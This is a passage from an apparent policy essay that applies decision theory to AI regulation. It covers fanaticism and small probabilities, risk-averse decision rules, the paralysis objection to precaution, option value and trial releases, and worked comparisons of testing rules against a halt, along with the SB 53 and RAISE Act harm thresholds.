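There are only three ways to respond. One can accept the last ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. One can, however large the prize, refuse some trade along the way, which they call timidity. Or one can say that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

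Denying that "better than" is transitive has the most obvious drawback. If an agency ranks rule B above rule A, C above B, and A above C, somebody can lead it through a series of apparent improvements until it has paid for several changes and is back at the rule it started with.

Timidity has implausible consequences. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a timid official says that no number of lives saved at 9.9% would be better. Suppose the plan is then altered so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That seems clearly better, since it risks one life for a tenfold gain that is 99 times as likely. A second alteration changes the numbers to 100,000 and 998, and each later one makes the same kind of trade. After 1,000 alterations, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody.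 The official must say that this plan is no better than the original, even though every alteration seemed to improve it.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are bad enough that we should accept the last ticket. Its main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one life, and spending it on research with a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research feels wrong, but gives reasons to distrust the feeling, including that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

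Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two odd results. The first is that multiplying every stake by the same number can reverse a ranking. Someone might prefer a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but prefer the certain option if both groups were a trillion times larger. The second is that a tiny difference in probability can outweigh any difference in the stakes, so that a trivial benefit ranks above an astronomical one because it is very slightly more likely.

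Another objection is that if the total value of the world has an upper limit, the value of saving a life today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how well things went for people in the distant past, such as the ancient Egyptians. An agency might have to find out how well their lives went before approving a rule. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this kind of argument and, according to Tarsney, finds compelling arguments on both sides.

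There are also strong arguments against reckless theories. Suppose a gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite and exceeds any prize the gamble can pay. Someone who maximizes expected value should therefore want to trade whatever they win for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected value, leads either to this kind of result or to something stranger. Reckless theories also imply that any chance of an infinite benefit outweighs every finite one, so a government that followed such a theory would have to stop funding hospitals and fund Wilkinson's speculative physics instead.

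### Limits on value

If welfare is bounded, as some climate economists assumed in arguing against the dismal theorem, people would refuse the devil's later trades, because an extra 10^1,000 years adds almost nothing to a life already near the upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness less plausible than a limit on goodness, since a year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when it follows many others.

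Tarsney shows that an upper limit on value doesn't remove fanaticism in the cases governments face. Humanity has some middling chance of surviving, and policies change that chance slightly, rather than offering a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping certain extinction. Suppose extinction scores 0, the upper limit is 1, and a good future would score within a trillionth of the limit. Saving 900 people can then add at most a trillionth to that future's score, while a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk adds about a billionth to the expected score, 1,000 times as much. Saving the 900 has more than negligible expected value only because humanity might die out anyway, which would leave the score far below the limit.

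Tarsney proves that no theory can avoid this without giving up something very plausible. Imagine 1,000 equally likely cases and a plan that saves 1,001 people in all of them. Someone who rejects fanaticism about small changes might always prefer saving one more person for certain to a 1-in-1,000 shift in the chance of something much better. They would then agree to save one more person in every case in exchange for saving 1,001 fewer in the first case. They would agree to the same exchange for the second case, the third, and so on. After 1,000 exchanges, every case has gained 1,000 people and lost 1,001, so the plan saves 1,000 people for certain, one fewer than at the start. A threshold of one in a billion leads to the same problem after a billion exchanges.

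Tarsney answers that rationality may require neither the fanatical preference nor its opposite, and that people may have no settled ranking in such cases. This may well be true, but it doesn't help an agency that has to decide.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore outcomes below some threshold of probability. Monton argues that one human life is too short for a person to expect a one-in-a-billion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this argument is weaker in ethics, because how the world goes depends on the decisions of many people, and across enough decisions even very unlikely gambles succeed. Governments also make many decisions, but they don't make a billion independent ones about extinction.

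The bigger problem is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%. If an analyst divides the catastrophe into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a chance of 1 in 100,000. Every scenario then falls below the threshold, so the analyst ignores the entire 1% risk.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst tails of the distribution as a whole, except to break ties. The result then doesn't depend on how finely an analyst divides the outcomes. But a slight difference in probability can still determine whether an outcome counts in full or for almost nothing. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the repaired rule ranks a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving one person above a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of saving everybody.

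A threshold may also matter less than its supporters hope. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but doesn't defeat the case for giving the far future priority. A threshold can only remove arguments that depend on probabilities below it, and many estimates of extinction risk are well above any threshold anyone has seriously proposed.

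### Shrinking extreme estimates

A more practical defence is to doubt the numbers. Phillips-Robins's advice to trust general experience over a noisy estimate has a standard mathematical form. If experience suggests that programmes of a given cost save m lives, with a spread of s, and a new study claims x lives with an error of e, then, with bell curves for both, the revised estimate is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

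Suppose m and s are both 10, and the error in each claim is as large as the claim:

| Lives the study claims | Revised estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0001 |

The wilder the claim, the less it changes the estimate, and Pascal's mugger gets nowhere.

This depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that the chance of a programme saving at least X lives follows a power law with exponent a. When a is 2, a promise ten times larger is 100 times less likely, so its expected value falls to a tenth. When a is 0.5, it is only about three times less likely, so its expected value triples and the mugger can again succeed by promising more. Forecasters' answers about AI disasters imply an exponent of 0.2, which is below 1, so expected losses also grow with the size of the disaster, although the world's population limits the number of deaths.

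Doubt can also raise the estimate of a small risk. If physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that figure assumes their argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it does. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, 100 times their figure. Officials should therefore be sceptical of extreme estimates, but this scepticism won't always favour the ordinary programme. Nor does it solve the devil's puzzle, where the probabilities are known for certain.

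### What caution does to small risks

Buchak's cautious rule gives very little weight to small chances of a gain. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-billion chance has a weight of 10^(−18), so a trillion lives count as a millionth of a life. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough gain can still outweigh its tiny probability unless welfare has a limit. At the same odds, 10^21 lives would count as 1,000.

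When the long shot protects against a loss, caution makes fanaticism worse. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, the same r makes a one-in-a-billion improvement count as almost 2,000 lives instead of 1,000. Other rules that attend to the tail go further. Suppose officials could remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion lives by letting some people die for certain. The most they would accept is:

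| Rule | Certain deaths worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0 |
| Expected value | 1,000 |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | 2,000 |
| 95% CVaR | 20,000 |
| Maximin | Just under a trillion |

Maximin is the most fanatical rule possible about losses because it ignores their probability. CVaR multiplies the weight on a loss by at most 20 here, but the result still grows without limit as the loss grows. VaR avoids fanaticism only because it works like Monton's threshold, and it has the same defects.

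The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has drawn a more disturbing conclusion from risk aversion. If what matters is the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, the worst outcome is not extinction but a long future full of misery, and a cautious person gives that outcome extra weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that survival leads to a happy future worth 1 with a 60% chance and a miserable one worth −1 with a 40% chance, while extinction is worth 0. Expected value favours survival, at 0.2. With r(p) = p² survival scores

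−1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28

so extinction comes out ahead, and a cautious person should apparently hasten it. Maximin would give the same verdict if any miserable future were possible at all.

One reply is that extinction can't be undone, whereas people in a bad future might be able to improve or end it. If half of the miserable futures would end up at 0 instead of −1, survival scores 0, and any greater improvement favours survival. Another reply is that hastening extinction would mean killing people who want to live, which most moral views forbid regardless of the effect on total welfare. A critic can also treat the conclusion as evidence against one of the premises, either the extra caution or the use of total welfare. Pettigrew's argument doesn't show that a government should want extinction, but it does show that officials must decide which case is worst before "be careful about the worst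 case" can guide them.

### Does the objection reach AI policy?

Many arguments for AI regulation don't rely on tiny probabilities. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, and people wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks. Shulman and Thornley rely on a risk of about this size, as does Jones, and their main cases don't depend on counting future generations. Calling such arguments fanatical confuses them with Bostrom's, which does rely on tiny probabilities.

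Counting only people now alive also caps the loss, which keeps very small probabilities from deciding the result. A one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk would save eight of those people on average. At $10 million a life, that is worth $80 million, so the $3 billion testing rule would fail. Counting a trillion future lives as well raises the value of the same cut to about $10 billion, so the rule would pass. The objection does apply in this second case, because the rule passes only when a tiny change in probability is multiplied by a trillion people who may never exist.

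A rule that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million falls between these cases. That is roughly the reduction at which American lives alone would justify the testing rule's compliance cost. Regulators often act on individual risks that small. If each of 330 million Americans faces a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 330 will die, and a rule that removes the risk will almost certainly save hundreds of people. The extinction rule has the same expected benefit, but because everyone lives or dies together, 999,999 times out of a million it makes no difference to anyone's survival. Officials who care only about the average will treat the two rules alike, while those who want to be fairly sure of achieving something will prefer the rule that removes separate risks.

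Even people who would ignore very small probabilities should be careful about judging each rule separately. Suppose a safety programme has 1,000 parts, each of which cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. An agency that ignored any change below 1 in 100,000 would reject every part, though together they would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save 8 million people on average. The agency could get the opposite answer by putting all the parts into one rule. It would do better to estimate the effect of the whole programme and then ask which parts contribute most for their cost.

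That still requires some evidence that the parts work. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk from AI, and an estimate that small could easily have the wrong sign. An agency can at least show how much its case depends on such numbers by reporting the result with and without counting future generations, and by giving the smallest cut in risk at which the rule would still pass the cost-benefit test.

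## Whether precaution forbids every option: the paralysis objection

A precaution against one danger can increase another. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein made this his main objection to the strong precautionary principle. He argued that if regulating an industry and leaving it alone could both cause serious harm, the principle forbids both and so can't guide officials.

The paralysis objection is clearest against the strictest versions of the precautionary principle. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, quotes one from 2002 testimony to the US Senate, which requires a risky activity to stop until science shows that the damage will not occur. This standard is higher than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and neither a developer's frontier model nor a government's ban on such models could meet it.

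A ban could delay cures and leave the world without defences that AI would help to build, such as faster vaccines against engineered diseases. And if only some countries slowed down, others might take the lead. *AI acceleration*, a commentary on the writer and investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes his fear that China might build superintelligence first, and compares that outcome with the philosopher Toby Ord's "world in chains", a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

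Past precautions have had side effects of this kind. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear reactors meant burning more coal, though opponents of nuclear power hadn't campaigned for that. *Safe stasis fallacy* takes this example from Lewis Anslow. When governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, some of the substitutes turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals. Substitutes could also cost much more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. The phase-out was still worthwhile. Side effects should be counted, but they don't by themselves make a precaution a mistake.

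### Miracles

Sunstein adds that regulators who look at worst cases should look at best cases too, since a new technology may bring miracles. Between two options with roughly equal worst cases, he would choose the one with a far better best case. By this reasoning, a small chance that AI ends most disease is as relevant as a small chance that it kills everyone.

How closely the two chances balance depends on how long the precaution lasts. Suppose, with invented odds, that AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of soon ending all death from illness and age, and the same chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. A permanent ban would deny everyone the benefit, so the two chances would roughly offset each other. A five-year delay would deny it only to those who die in the meantime, about 300 million people at present rates. At these odds, the expected loss is 300,000 lives from the delay and 8 million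 from the catastrophe. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it removes more than about 4% of the risk of catastrophe, though it may remove none if nobody uses the five years to make AI safer.

### Rules for each use, and redress afterwards

Some critics of AI precaution think regulators are attempting the impossible. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management works only when people know what might go wrong. Generative AI is complex and changeable, and people will use it within social systems that nobody fully understands either. No advance check can prevent a harm that nobody could have foreseen, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell recommends rules for particular uses, plans for remedying harm, and insurance.

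Regulating each use of AI separately is sensible for most of what AI does. A medical regulator knows far more about the possible harms of a diagnostic tool than about the possible harms of "AI", and a rule for diagnostic tools doesn't delay translation software. This approach works less well when the danger lies in an ability that the same model brings to every use, such as the ability to design a pathogen. Redress after harm also works only if there are survivors to compensate and a company that can pay them.

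Even a company that can pay for the harm it causes may not be careful enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that charging developers for that harm leads to the best outcome if developers and society agree about the risk. More optimistic developers expect to pay less. A developer that must pay for all the damage will still release a product worth $5 billion if it expects $1 billion of damage, even if society expects $10 billion.

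### When standing still is dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the paralysis objection a mathematical form. The paper begins with a yearly risk of catastrophe that depends only on the level of technology. The yearly risks add up to a total risk X, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Faster progress lowers X because society spends less time at each level of technology.

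Suppose, with invented figures, that technology spends 20 years in a stage with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1%, then 50 years in a stage with a yearly risk of 0.5%, and is safe after that. The yearly risks add up to 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27, which gives a 24% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the speed of progress halves that sum and lowers the chance to 13%. But the riskier stage then starts after 10 years instead of 20, so the chance of catastrophe in the first 20 years rises from 2% to 6%. People living then could easily think that faster progress had made the world less safe.

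If progress stops during the first stage, the 0.1% annual risk continues and catastrophe is eventually certain. But the total risk in the society that stops takes 135 years to reach that of the society that advances quickly. Someone who counts only people now alive could therefore prefer to stop, so this argument for speed mostly appeals to those who care about the distant future.

The argument also assumes that risk eventually falls to almost nothing. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think risk could fall because richer societies will pay more for safety. Suppose a planner can lower the yearly risk δ by m% by giving up 1% of consumption C, and let V be the value of the future. At the best policy, the well-being lost from giving up a little more consumption equals the value of the risk removed. With the welfare formula used earlier, this gives

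δ = C^(1−θ) / (m × V)

When θ is 2 and people are already rich, V hardly changes, so doubling consumption roughly halves the risk. Risk rises at first, while people are too poor to pay for much safety, and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists have drawn for pollution. When θ is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly, or not at all, so catastrophe is eventually certain. The studies that Lashkari cited against Jones put θ below 1.

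No such planner exists for AI. In a forum thread on the 2020 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter endorses Carl Shulman's criticism that the draft treats risk policy as a single decision by the whole world. Competing companies and countries may spend far less on safety than the formula recommends, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough. Growiec and Prettner model an AI-run world in which risk grows with consumption and nobody reduces it. In their model, a planner with θ above 1 tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. A high θ therefore favours growth if richer people buy safety, but counts against it if they can't.

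Another condition is that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances, and divide the danger by (1 + t)² after t years. If the danger before these measures grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk is finite. If faster progress makes it grow like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and nobody survives in the long run. AI resembles this example if models improve faster but laws and international agreements still take just as long. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about science in general. A programme that speeds science up by a year adds a year of exposure to dangerous technology, so it must also cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to lower the total.

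Finally, speed may add danger, for example by giving developers less time to check each model. Suppose the yearly risk from haste rises with the square of the speed. Doubling the speed halves the number of years, which halves the total from existing dangers. But it also quadruples the yearly risk from haste, so the total from haste doubles. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for two invented cases. In the first, at today's speed, existing dangers contribute 0.20 to X and haste contributes 0.05. The second case swaps these figures.

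| Speed of progress | Mostly existing dangers | Mostly haste |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 35% | 18% |
| Today's | 22% | 22% |
| Twice today's | 18% | 35% |
| Four times today's | 22% | 56% |

In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the speed with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that speed, slowing down reduces consumption and makes people less safe. This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but it doesn't establish that AI companies are now moving too slowly, because that depends on which column of the table is closer to the truth.

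### How defenders of precaution answer

Defenders can first point out that maximin never forbids every option. It ranks options by their worst cases, so it favors some over others unless those worst cases are equally bad, and for most technologies they aren't. For example, refusing to approve a new pesticide may at worst raise food prices, which is much better than permanently poisoning a river by approving it.

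The worst cases of banning AI and allowing it might be equally bad. Allowing it could end in extinction, but so could a ban, if a society without AI's help failed to stop an engineered pandemic. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic removes fanciful disasters from the comparison, provided officials apply the same standard to the dangers of a ban. But if they consider both extinctions realistic, they still have to judge which is more likely, and maximin was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

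Keeping the precaution proportionate helps more, because a short delay has much smaller side effects than a ban. Suppose an AI would halve present death rates but carries a 1% risk of extinction, half of which testing could remove. Each month of delay would add about 0.03 percentage points to the average person's risk of death. If each month of testing removes half of the removable risk that remains, the first five months cut the risk of extinction by 0.25, 0.125, 0.063, 0.031 and 0.016 points. The first three months prevent more deaths than they cause, the fourth prevents about as many as it causes, and the fifth causes more than it prevents. The figures are invented, but the method shows why risk on both sides need not lead to paralysis, because officials can stop adding precautions when the next one would do more harm than good.

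Kaivanto traces the deadlock to people who treat one kind of harm as infinitely bad. An environmentalist may refuse to accept the loss of a species for any amount of money, while the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, has argued that speculative harms should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. People with such views can't bargain with each other. Kaivanto argues that weaker versions of both positions are compatible, since they only require officials to count the harm from wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm from wrongly allowing it.

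### What waiting is worth

When officials could err in either direction, it matters which mistake they could correct later. Kaivanto traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about building on wilderness. If people may soon learn how valuable the wilderness is, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, because they can still build next year but can't restore the wilderness once they have built. Economists call this benefit option value.

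Suppose that a new model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $50 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance of causing a $400 billion disaster. Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × $50 billion − 0.1 × $400 billion = $5 billion

on average, so it beats a permanent ban, which is worth nothing. If a year's research would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would cost $5 billion of the benefits, waiting is worth 0.9 × $45 billion = $40.5 billion. The gain comes almost entirely from being able to cancel the release. Changing the assumptions changes the answer:

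| Assumption | Release now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Research finds every danger | $5 billion | $40.5 billion |
| Research finds half of the dangers | $5 billion | $20.5 billion |
| Research finds nothing, and release follows | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Early release reveals the danger, and undoing it costs $10 billion | $44 billion | $40.5 billion |

Economists' models of AI adoption differ on the same points. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise them, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risk of disaster over time whether or not it uses AI, which is a reason to adopt it slowly. Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it, which can justify adopting it faster if they can also reverse adoption, as in the last row of the table. Both assumptions are partly true. Researchers can study some dangers in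 a laboratory, but others, such as AI's effects on politics, may appear only after millions of people have used it.

Greater uncertainty doesn't always justify greater caution, even when harm is irreversible. Kaivanto cites a 2000 paper by Christian Gollier and colleagues on pollutants that build up as people consume. They found that more scientific uncertainty is a reason to consume less now if people's preferences meet a condition, which in the welfare formula used here is that θ is at most 1. When θ is higher, people who expect to learn more may reasonably consume more today, because they can count on adapting later.

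Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a cure arrives. Option value therefore supports waiting only if the irreversible harm that delay may prevent is greater than the irreversible harm it causes.

### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto offers a way to decide when officials should wait for evidence and when they should act at once. The calculation starts with a ratio:

R = (chance it is safe × cost of wrongly blocking it) / (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

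It also depends on how well science can tell harmful technologies from safe ones. Kaivanto measures this with d′, the gap between the average test scores of the two kinds, in standard deviations. Officials block a technology if its score exceeds a cutoff, which they set to minimise the expected cost of mistakes:

cutoff = ln(R)/d′ + d′/2

Here a safe technology scores 0 on average. When R is very small, the cutoff is so low that practically any result would lead to blocking, so there is no point in waiting for one. This is a red light. When R is very large, practically no result would lead to blocking, and the light is green. In between, the evidence could change the decision, and officials should wait and monitor, which is amber. If officials act at once when the chance of a result that changes their minds is below 1%, the limits are roughly:

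| Power of the evidence, d′ | Red if R is below | Green if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 775 |

For the model in the option-value example, R is 45/40, or about 1.1, which is amber unless the evidence is worthless. If the possible disaster cost $10 trillion, R would be 0.045, which is red when d′ is 1 but amber when d′ is 2. Weak science is therefore a reason to decide now, by avoiding the larger expected cost, rather than wait for more studies of the same quality. Kaivanto adds that people who stop trusting science altogether behave as if d′ were 0, so one camp demands a ban and the other demands no limits.

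Side effects enter the calculation through R. If a ban would let a pandemic spread, wrongly blocking AI does more harm and correctly blocking it does less good, so a red light becomes less likely. But officials can't estimate these effects without knowing what a technology will be used for. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that Kaivanto thinks the method can't be applied to them, only to particular products built on them. That supports Howell's preference for rules about uses, but leaves a regulator of frontier models without the numbers required for the formula.

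### Limited release before approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose an intermediate step in which the regulator lets a developer release a risky system to a limited number of people as a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve it for the whole population or withdraw it. Systems can skip the trial if their expected benefits already exceed their expected harm to everyone. The regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is to set the right tax, but not to limit the number of users directly.

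The best size for the trial depends on Λ, the ratio of the expected gain per person from deciding with better information to the expected net harm per trial user. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the share of the population in the trial, the best share is (Λ/2)². If Λ is 0.2, for example, the trial should include 1% of the population. If the expected harm per user is ten times higher, the trial should be a hundred times smaller.

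Companies sometimes restrict releases themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a limited group through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of the trials they mean. In their model, though, developers left to themselves run trials that are too large, because most of the harm falls on other people.

The scheme depends on two assumptions that could fail for catastrophic risks. The first is that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small trial can do only a little damage. That is reasonable for misinformation, but one user could be enough to release a pathogen, and a stolen copy of a model wouldn't stay within the trial. The second is that the regulator can withdraw the system. If it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues find that a trial has no value, and the regulator should allow the systems whose expected benefits exceed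 expected harm and forbid the rest. For the worst dangers, the useful tests are those that developers or outside experts can run before anyone else has access.

### Which precautions survive

The paralysis objection defeats any rule that requires proof of safety only from those who want to use a technology. Such a rule seems to give clear answers because it ignores the dangers of blocking the technology. Once officials count those dangers, the rule forbids every option. The objection is weaker against maximin, which still selects an option whenever one has a clearly milder worst case. It has little force against the weak precautionary principle, which only bars officials from using uncertainty as an excuse to delay protective measures.

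A temporary precaution withstands the paralysis objection best if officials expect to learn something from it and can reverse it. Unlike a permanent ban, it keeps most of AI's possible benefits available. Its supporters still need rough estimates of how much testing will reveal and how much will be lost by waiting, so this approach is closer to maximizing expected welfare than to a rule that avoids probabilities. They also need a reason to believe that the delay will end, because a pause that governments keep renewing eventually becomes a ban. With an expiry date, officials would have to justify each extension by what they had learned since the last one.

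## One AI rule judged by each criterion, and what current rules imply

The comparison so far has mostly been between the testing rule and doing nothing. Adding a third option, a halt to frontier AI development, makes it easier to see where the criteria disagree. The figures in this example are invented. They are in units of welfare, where 0 is the level if frontier AI advanced no further.

| Option | AI goes well | Ordinary harm | Catastrophe |
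|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +100 (94.9%) | −20 (5%) | −5,000 (0.1%) |
| Testing rule | +92 (96%) | −20 (3.95%) | −5,000 (0.05%) |
| Halt | 0 for certain | – | – |

Testing costs 8 units when AI goes well, through delay and compliance. In return it prevents about a fifth of the ordinary harms and half of the catastrophes. The expected values are

no rule: 0.949 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 88.9

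testing: 0.96 × 92 − 0.0395 × 20 − 0.0005 × 5,000 = 85.0

so someone who maximises expected welfare would choose no rule. Testing gains 2.5 units from the catastrophes it prevents and 0.2 from the ordinary harms, but it loses 6.6 from the good outcomes.

CVaR here is the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases. Without a rule, those cases consist of the catastrophe and most of the ordinary harm, and their average is (−5 − 0.98) / 0.05, or about −120. With testing, catastrophe and ordinary harm together make up only 4% of all cases, so the remaining 1% comes from the good outcomes, and the average is (−2.5 − 0.79 + 0.92) / 0.05, or about −47.

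| Criterion | No rule | Testing | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | 88.9 | 85.0 | 0 | No rule |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | 78.1 | 78.2 | 0 | Testing, barely |
| 95% VaR | −20 | +92 | 0 | Testing |
| 95% CVaR | −120 | −47 | 0 | Halt |
| Maximin | −5,000 | −5,000 | 0 | Halt |

(These are amounts of welfare, so higher is better in every row.)

Testing ranks first under VaR for a poor reason. It lowers the total chance of a bad outcome from 5.1% to 4%, which happens to fall below the 5% threshold. If testing halved the risk of catastrophe but didn't reduce ordinary harm, its VaR would also be −20, and the halt would rank first.

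Maximin ranks testing and no rule equally, because a catastrophe is possible under both. If the halt could also end at −5,000, for instance through the engineered pandemic described earlier, all three options would tie. CVaR handles that possibility better because it depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the halt carried a 0.05% chance of the same catastrophe, its worst 5% of cases would average −50, slightly below testing's −47, and CVaR would favor testing over the halt.

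The answer depends on the version of the precautionary principle. The weak version allows any of the three options. A version that requires proof of safety forbids the first two, and it also forbids the halt once the pandemic is a possibility. Gardiner's version doesn't recommend the halt, because it applies only when people care little about the possible gain, and they would care about a 96% chance of 92 units.

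The milder ways of using CVaR favour testing. One is to give CVaR a weight of λ and the mean the rest. The scores are then 88.9 − 208.5λ for no rule, 85.0 − 132.4λ for testing and 0 for the halt, so testing comes first for any λ between about 5% and 64%. Another is a cap, where officials rule out any option whose worst 5% of cases average below −100. This excludes having no rule, and of the two remaining options, testing has a far better mean than the halt.

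### When officials dispute the probability

The catastrophe's 0.1% chance is the figure people would argue about most. Call it p, and suppose testing always halves it, with the good outcomes taking up whatever probability is left over. The expected values become

no rule: 94 − 5,100p

testing: 87.576 − 2,546p

Testing becomes better than no rule when p reaches about 0.25%, and the halt becomes better than testing at about 3.4%. If −5,000 stood for human extinction, testing would be the best option at both medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The two groups could therefore agree on the rule even though their estimates differ eightfold. The halt would be the best option at the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

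Now suppose officials can say only that p lies between 0.1% and 5%.

| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.9 | −161 | 161 |
| Testing | 85.0 | −39.7 | 39.7 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 88.9 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which selects the option with the best worst-case expected value, picks the halt. Minimax regret picks testing. Officials who choose no rule may regret not having halted, and those who halt may regret losing almost 89 units to avoid a very small risk. The largest possible regret from testing is smaller than either of these. But if officials raise the top of the range from 5% to 7%, the largest regret from testing rises to 90.6 and minimax regret switches to the halt.

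### Which results depend on the invented numbers

Fairly small changes to the inputs would change most of the choices in these tables. At a p of 0.1%, testing would have the highest expected value if it cost less than about 4 units when AI goes well, instead of 8, or if the catastrophe were about 12,700 units bad instead of 5,000. The halt ranks first under CVaR partly because of the 5% cutoff. With a 10% cutoff, testing would rank first, averaging +22 across the worst 10% of cases compared with −11 for no rule.

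The least discussed input may matter most. The example assumes that testing removes half of the risk of catastrophe, and the range of p over which testing has the highest expected value depends heavily on that share:

| Share of catastrophe risk that testing removes | Testing is best from | Halt is best from |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.14% | 17% |

If tests hardly work, then at almost every level of danger officials should either leave AI alone or stop it. Tests that work very well are the best choice at nearly every probability of catastrophe that people seriously defend.

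Under maximin, testing and no rule tie whatever the figures are, as long as the same catastrophe remains possible under both. But every comparison with the halt depends on the assumption that a world without frontier AI is safe.

### Harm thresholds in state laws

Legislators rarely name a decision criterion, so readers have to infer it from what a law requires. California's SB 53 was the first US law on frontier AI safety. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

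SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to a disaster above the threshold given earlier (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both that amount of harm and one of these three kinds of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists all four as if any one were enough.

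The single-incident condition gives some weight to the tail. Sixty accidents that each kill one person have the same expected toll as one accident that kills 60, but only the large accident counts as a catastrophe under SB 53. Above the threshold, a company's specific duties are the same for a risk to 60 people as for a risk to 6 billion. The legislature wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it put this in the law's findings, not among its duties.

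The phrase "foreseeable and material" is used in place of a probability, like Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic. A company can't tell from it whether a 1-in-10,000 chance is material.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature in 2025, used a different standard. It covered "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. At $10 million a life, 100 deaths are valued at $1 billion, so the two halves of that threshold matched, perhaps by coincidence. The bill also barred companies from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Among these states, this provision came closest to limiting the risk itself, because a court would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

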